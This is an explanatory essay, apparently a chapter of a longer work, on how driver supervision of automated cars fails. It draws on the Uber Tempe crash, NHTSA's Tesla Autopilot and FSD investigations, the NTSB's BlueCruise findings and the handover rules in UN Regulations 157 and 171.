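People usually discover a missed intervention only when the car hits something. Investigators can then use the car's records to work out what the software detected and where the driver was looking, sometimes to a tenth of a second. Their findings are useful for checking the rules for handover, which limit how long a driver may look away or take to respond.

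### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a prototype automated car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. The software was meant to drive a mapped route without help, but a safety driver was responsible for supervising it, as the driver of a Level 2 car is.

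The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates accidents to find their causes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

| Before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Not yet detected | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
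| 5.6 s | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continues at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object, stationary | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, stationary, then moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, in the car's path | The software detects an emergency but holds back the brakes |
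| 1 s | Bicycle, in the car's path | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | Bicycle, in the car's path | The safety driver turns the wheel, at 63 km/h |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to allow for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to look out for them.

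The changing classification was a sign of uncertainty, similar to the disagreement between models that Filos and colleagues used as a warning of crashes. The software kept changing its classification for about four seconds without alerting the safety driver.

When the software finally detected an emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Stopping in that distance required braking at more than 7 m/s², Uber's limit for the software. In such emergencies, the software delayed braking for one second, without an alert, so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could act. If braking within the limit could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false detections would make the car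 brake hard unnecessarily.

Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation shows that this limit mattered a good deal, assuming that the car starts to brake 1.2 seconds before impact and that the pedestrian is still in its path.

| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s² per second, as Uber allowed at the time | 56 km/h |
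| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s² per second, as Uber allowed after the crash | 37 km/h |

Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have achieved little. Uber also had to let the car brake more abruptly, which makes a false alarm more dangerous for traffic behind the car.

### What Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system on. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system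 was designed to respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reproduced the crash on a test track with a dummy, a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

Uber had also removed a second employee, who until autumn 2017 sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave that job to the driver, who could do it on a simpler tablet. The change let Uber run more cars. A second person might have noticed the pedestrian, and would probably have noticed the phone.

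The safety driver's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the 39 minutes on public roads. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. Uber prohibited phones and had a camera pointing at her, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked her recordings. Uber did check some recordings, usually after someone had reported a problem, and in less than a year these checks turned up 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule.

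The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring by someone who has come to rely on a system. The gradual decline that Mackworth measured doesn't explain her distraction well, because the programme was already playing when she reached the public road. Experience with the route may have contributed, since she had completed it 73 times in automated mode and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

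About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the driver that it was switching itself off, and she took control 3 seconds later. On the same trip, with the same phone still beside her, she failed to notice an error that came without a warning.

### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend could have stopped in time.

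This estimate is cautious. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact. But a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. At the deceleration of 9 m/s² police measured on this road, the car needs about 22 metres to stop, so the driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking.

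An average supervisor in the French simulator would have reacted well within that time, but some drivers on the Swedish test track had about 3 seconds to avoid an object and still hit it. The evidence supports the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would "likely" have had enough time, but not a much stronger one.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. This ranking is debatable, because a company can't reliably stop every employee from looking at a phone but can have safeguards for when one does. Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car, real-time monitoring of the driver's attention, Volvo's emergency braking left on and a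 top speed of 40 km/h.

### Autopilot and hazards in plain view

One crash can't show whether a problem is common, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated many crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. It opened the investigation in August 2021 and upgraded it in 2022 under the number EA22-002. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that NHTSA looked at 956 crashes and set aside more than half, for example because data were missing, Autopilot was off or someone else was at fault.

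In its closing report, NHTSA describes 211 crashes that killed 14 people and injured 49. It analysed 143 in detail, and for 109 of those it could measure how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share of the 109 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 s | 50 | 46% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| More than 10 s | 19 | 17% |

In the evidence-accumulation model described earlier, a driver who watches a stationary obstacle from 5 seconds away starts to brake 3.5 seconds before they would reach it in manual driving, or 2 seconds before with the lower gain that represents reduced alertness. At 100 km/h, even the less alert driver could stop in time, but only by braking hard, at about 7 m/s². So lack of time can't explain most of the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds. These drivers were probably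 looking elsewhere, or saw the hazard and expected the car to deal with it.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. It quotes Tesla's admission that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update. The update made warnings larger and placed them higher on the screen in two models, and it introduced a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who had repeatedly ignored warnings.

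According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars by January 2026, or 98.8 per cent. This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it measures only how many cars have the software. When NHTSA closed the original case in 2024, it opened another to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA wrote to Tesla that updated cars had later crashed in all three of the ways that the investigation had identified. IoT World Today reported that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

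Further crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it, since crashes could have fallen by half and still included all three types. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need the number of crashes per kilometre with Autopilot on, before and after the update, on similar roads. The suspension also applies only to inattention that the car detects, and field data from the earlier Model 3 study suggest that drivers learn how long they can look away before the car escalates its warnings.

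### BlueCruise and the limits of a camera

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night in separate crashes, killing three people in total. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the car before either impact.

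In both crashes, a vehicle ahead had just swerved round the stationary car. Experiments by Gold et al. and Victor et al. used the same kind of event, so the hazard was well known.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at 120 km/h. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, its driver looked mostly at the central screen, where the navigation directions would have appeared. He looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system still classed him as attentive and gave no alert.

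The reason was how Ford had set the timer. The first alert came after 5 seconds of continuously looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the count. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away. At 120 km/h, the car travels 160 metres in each 4.8-second interval.

In the Philadelphia crash, the driver-monitoring system classified the driver, with high confidence, as watching the road throughout the last 5 seconds. Its camera image from two seconds before the impact showed a dark object in her hand above the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone, and that the system could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road behind it. She had also been drinking, and was travelling at 117 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72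 km/h. The monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment, and BlueCruise let drivers set a speed well above the limit.

Even a driver who knew BlueCruise well could have expected too much of it. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 105 km/h, since at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving. The car may therefore stop every day behind traffic that halts in front of it, but not slow for a vehicle that broke down before coming into view. Ford did not explain this in the owner's manual. In ordinary use, a driver can discover the limit only by encountering such a vehicle at high speed.

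The separate emergency braking system did not help either. It required the highest level of confidence, on a scale of 0 to 5, that an obstacle was real. In Philadelphia, the combined camera and radar data first showed a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 metres, and the confidence level was still 0.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond, which it linked to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to impairment. It recommended that Ford count short glances away from the road over a longer period, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. These changes would probably have produced an alert in San Antonio, but they would do less for a driver who looks at the road and waits for the car to brake.

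### Tesla's supervised driving system

Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles city streets and junctions. NHTSA has been investigating it on two grounds. The first investigation, into how FSD performs in fog, sun glare and dust, began in October 2024 after a Tesla with FSD on struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to cover more than 3.2 million cars, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. FSD relies on cameras alone, and a separate function should warn the driver when visibility is too poor for them. NHTSA has evidence that this function can fail to detect poor visibility or warn too late, and it knows of cases in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it.

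If this is right, the failure is especially hard for a driver to catch. The warning depends on the same cameras that the fog has blinded, so the car may be least able to alert the driver when they are failing. Drivers who see the fog still can't tell how well the cameras are working in it.

The other investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that NHTSA was examining 62 complaints by December, and that many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Both statements can be true, since Level 2 does not guarantee a warning.

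In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes in the United States in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). They also questioned how much the public can learn from partly redacted federal records.

### Why crash files give no failure rate

It is tempting to turn these numbers into a statement about how often supervision fails. The calculation would be

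failure rate = hazards that neither car nor driver handled / all hazards that the car failed to handle

Crash files record some of the hazards that drivers failed to handle, but not how many they faced, so the files alone cannot give a failure rate. NHTSA's files are consistent with very different rates for the 59 Autopilot crashes in which a hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds. If drivers had faced 1,000 such hazards without help from the car, they would have failed in 5.9 per cent of cases, but if they had faced a million, they would have failed in 0.006 per cent.

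The count of crashes is incomplete too. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post in an online forum. Its data transmissions did not include direct signs of a crash, such as whether the airbags had deployed. The NTSB also found that manufacturers differ in how many incidents they report and how they learn of them, so NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive. A company whose cars report every collision automatically will look worse than one that relies on reports from customers.

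The crash files alone also cannot show how dangerous it is to look away. The calculation needs the share of time supervisors look away in general, which has to come from recordings of ordinary driving. In an invented example, 90 per cent of drivers who crashed had been looking away. If supervisors look away 30 per cent of the time in general, the risk while looking away is 21 times the risk while watching the road (0.9/0.3 divided by 0.1/0.7). If they look away 90 per cent of the time, the two risks are equal.

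Crash investigations are much better at showing how a failure happened than how often such failures occur. For example, a 0.2-second glance reset Ford's timer, and this flaw could be found and can be fixed without estimating that rate.

### Ten seconds for a Level 3 driver

United Nations vehicle regulations apply in the many countries that have adopted them, but not in the United States. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

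The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The car has to keep driving after it issues one, and must make the signal more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. In a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre.

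The next table gives the distance the car needs if it holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before it gets there. It can't do this for a crash that appears 100 metres ahead, so the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. The 10 seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to take over, and a hazard may be less than 10 seconds away.

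This is a sensible division of labour, and Bainbridge's argument supports it. It also makes the time limit less critical than it looks, because if the car can handle the hazard alone, a slow driver mainly causes an unnecessary stop on the motorway.

Most drivers in experiments act well within the 10-second limit. The lognormal curve fitted to the simulator studies implies that about 0.16% of drivers would need longer. In the Australian trial with a video and no urgent hazard, about 10% did. The limit will therefore be too short for some people at a routine handover.

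The limit does not help drivers who respond quickly but without understanding the situation. Someone who grabs the wheel and brakes after 2 seconds has taken over, so the car would not start a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Shanghai driver who braked promptly and then crashed while merging would have met the limit easily.

### Checking that the driver is available

A Level 3 driver must not sleep or leave the seat. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to have detected at least two separate signs in the past 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as a blink, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control. If it hasn't, it must warn the driver and, if the driver doesn't respond, issue a transition demand within 15 seconds.

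Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after giving the required signs. The car may take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 and wait another 10 before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2 km in those 55 seconds. This delay is acceptable only because a working Level 3 system is still driving safely, and it would be far more dangerous in a Level 2 car.

These signs show that someone is awake, but they are weak evidence of fitness to drive. The driver in Philadelphia was upright with her eyes open, and would probably have passed such a check. China's standard GB 44721-2026 likewise requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over. How much this requirement adds depends on what counts as able. A camera can detect closed eyes fairly directly, but it has to infer drunkenness or deep absorption in a film from subtler signs.

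### Warnings for a Level 2 driver

UN Regulation 171, which has covered Level 2 systems since September 2024, sets out a sequence of warnings for drivers who stop supervising. The car first prompts the driver to look at the road or hold the wheel, then repeats the prompt more insistently, then warns the driver to take over the steering. If the driver still does not respond, the car stops itself.

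The car can give all of these warnings without having detected a hazard, so they are useful against silent failures, when an attentive driver may notice what the software has missed. But the sequence can take many seconds, and a warning may come too late for a driver who needs to act within three. Regulation 171 has no equivalent of the 10-second wait for a takeover, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be ready at every moment.

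The legal time limit therefore does not cover drivers who supervise Level 2 cars, including those in all the Autopilot, BlueCruise and FSD crashes described here. In the United States, manufacturers decide even the sequence of attention warnings. The NTSB has called for federal performance requirements for driver monitoring and says they are urgently needed.

### The market moves towards supervision

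BMW and Mercedes-Benz, two of the few companies to have sold Level 3 cars, reportedly pulled back from Level 3 in 2026, while hands-free Level 2 systems continued to spread. The rules help explain why Level 3 is commercially difficult. A hands-free Level 2 car can offer much of the same comfort on the motorway, and its manufacturer can leave the hardest cases to the driver.

The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is larger than it feels to the driver. BlueCruise's cruise control ignored stationary cars when travelling above 105 km/h, which would have been an unacceptable defect in a Level 3 system. Because Ford sold BlueCruise as Level 2, it could treat this as a limitation for the driver to cover, even without mentioning it in the manual.
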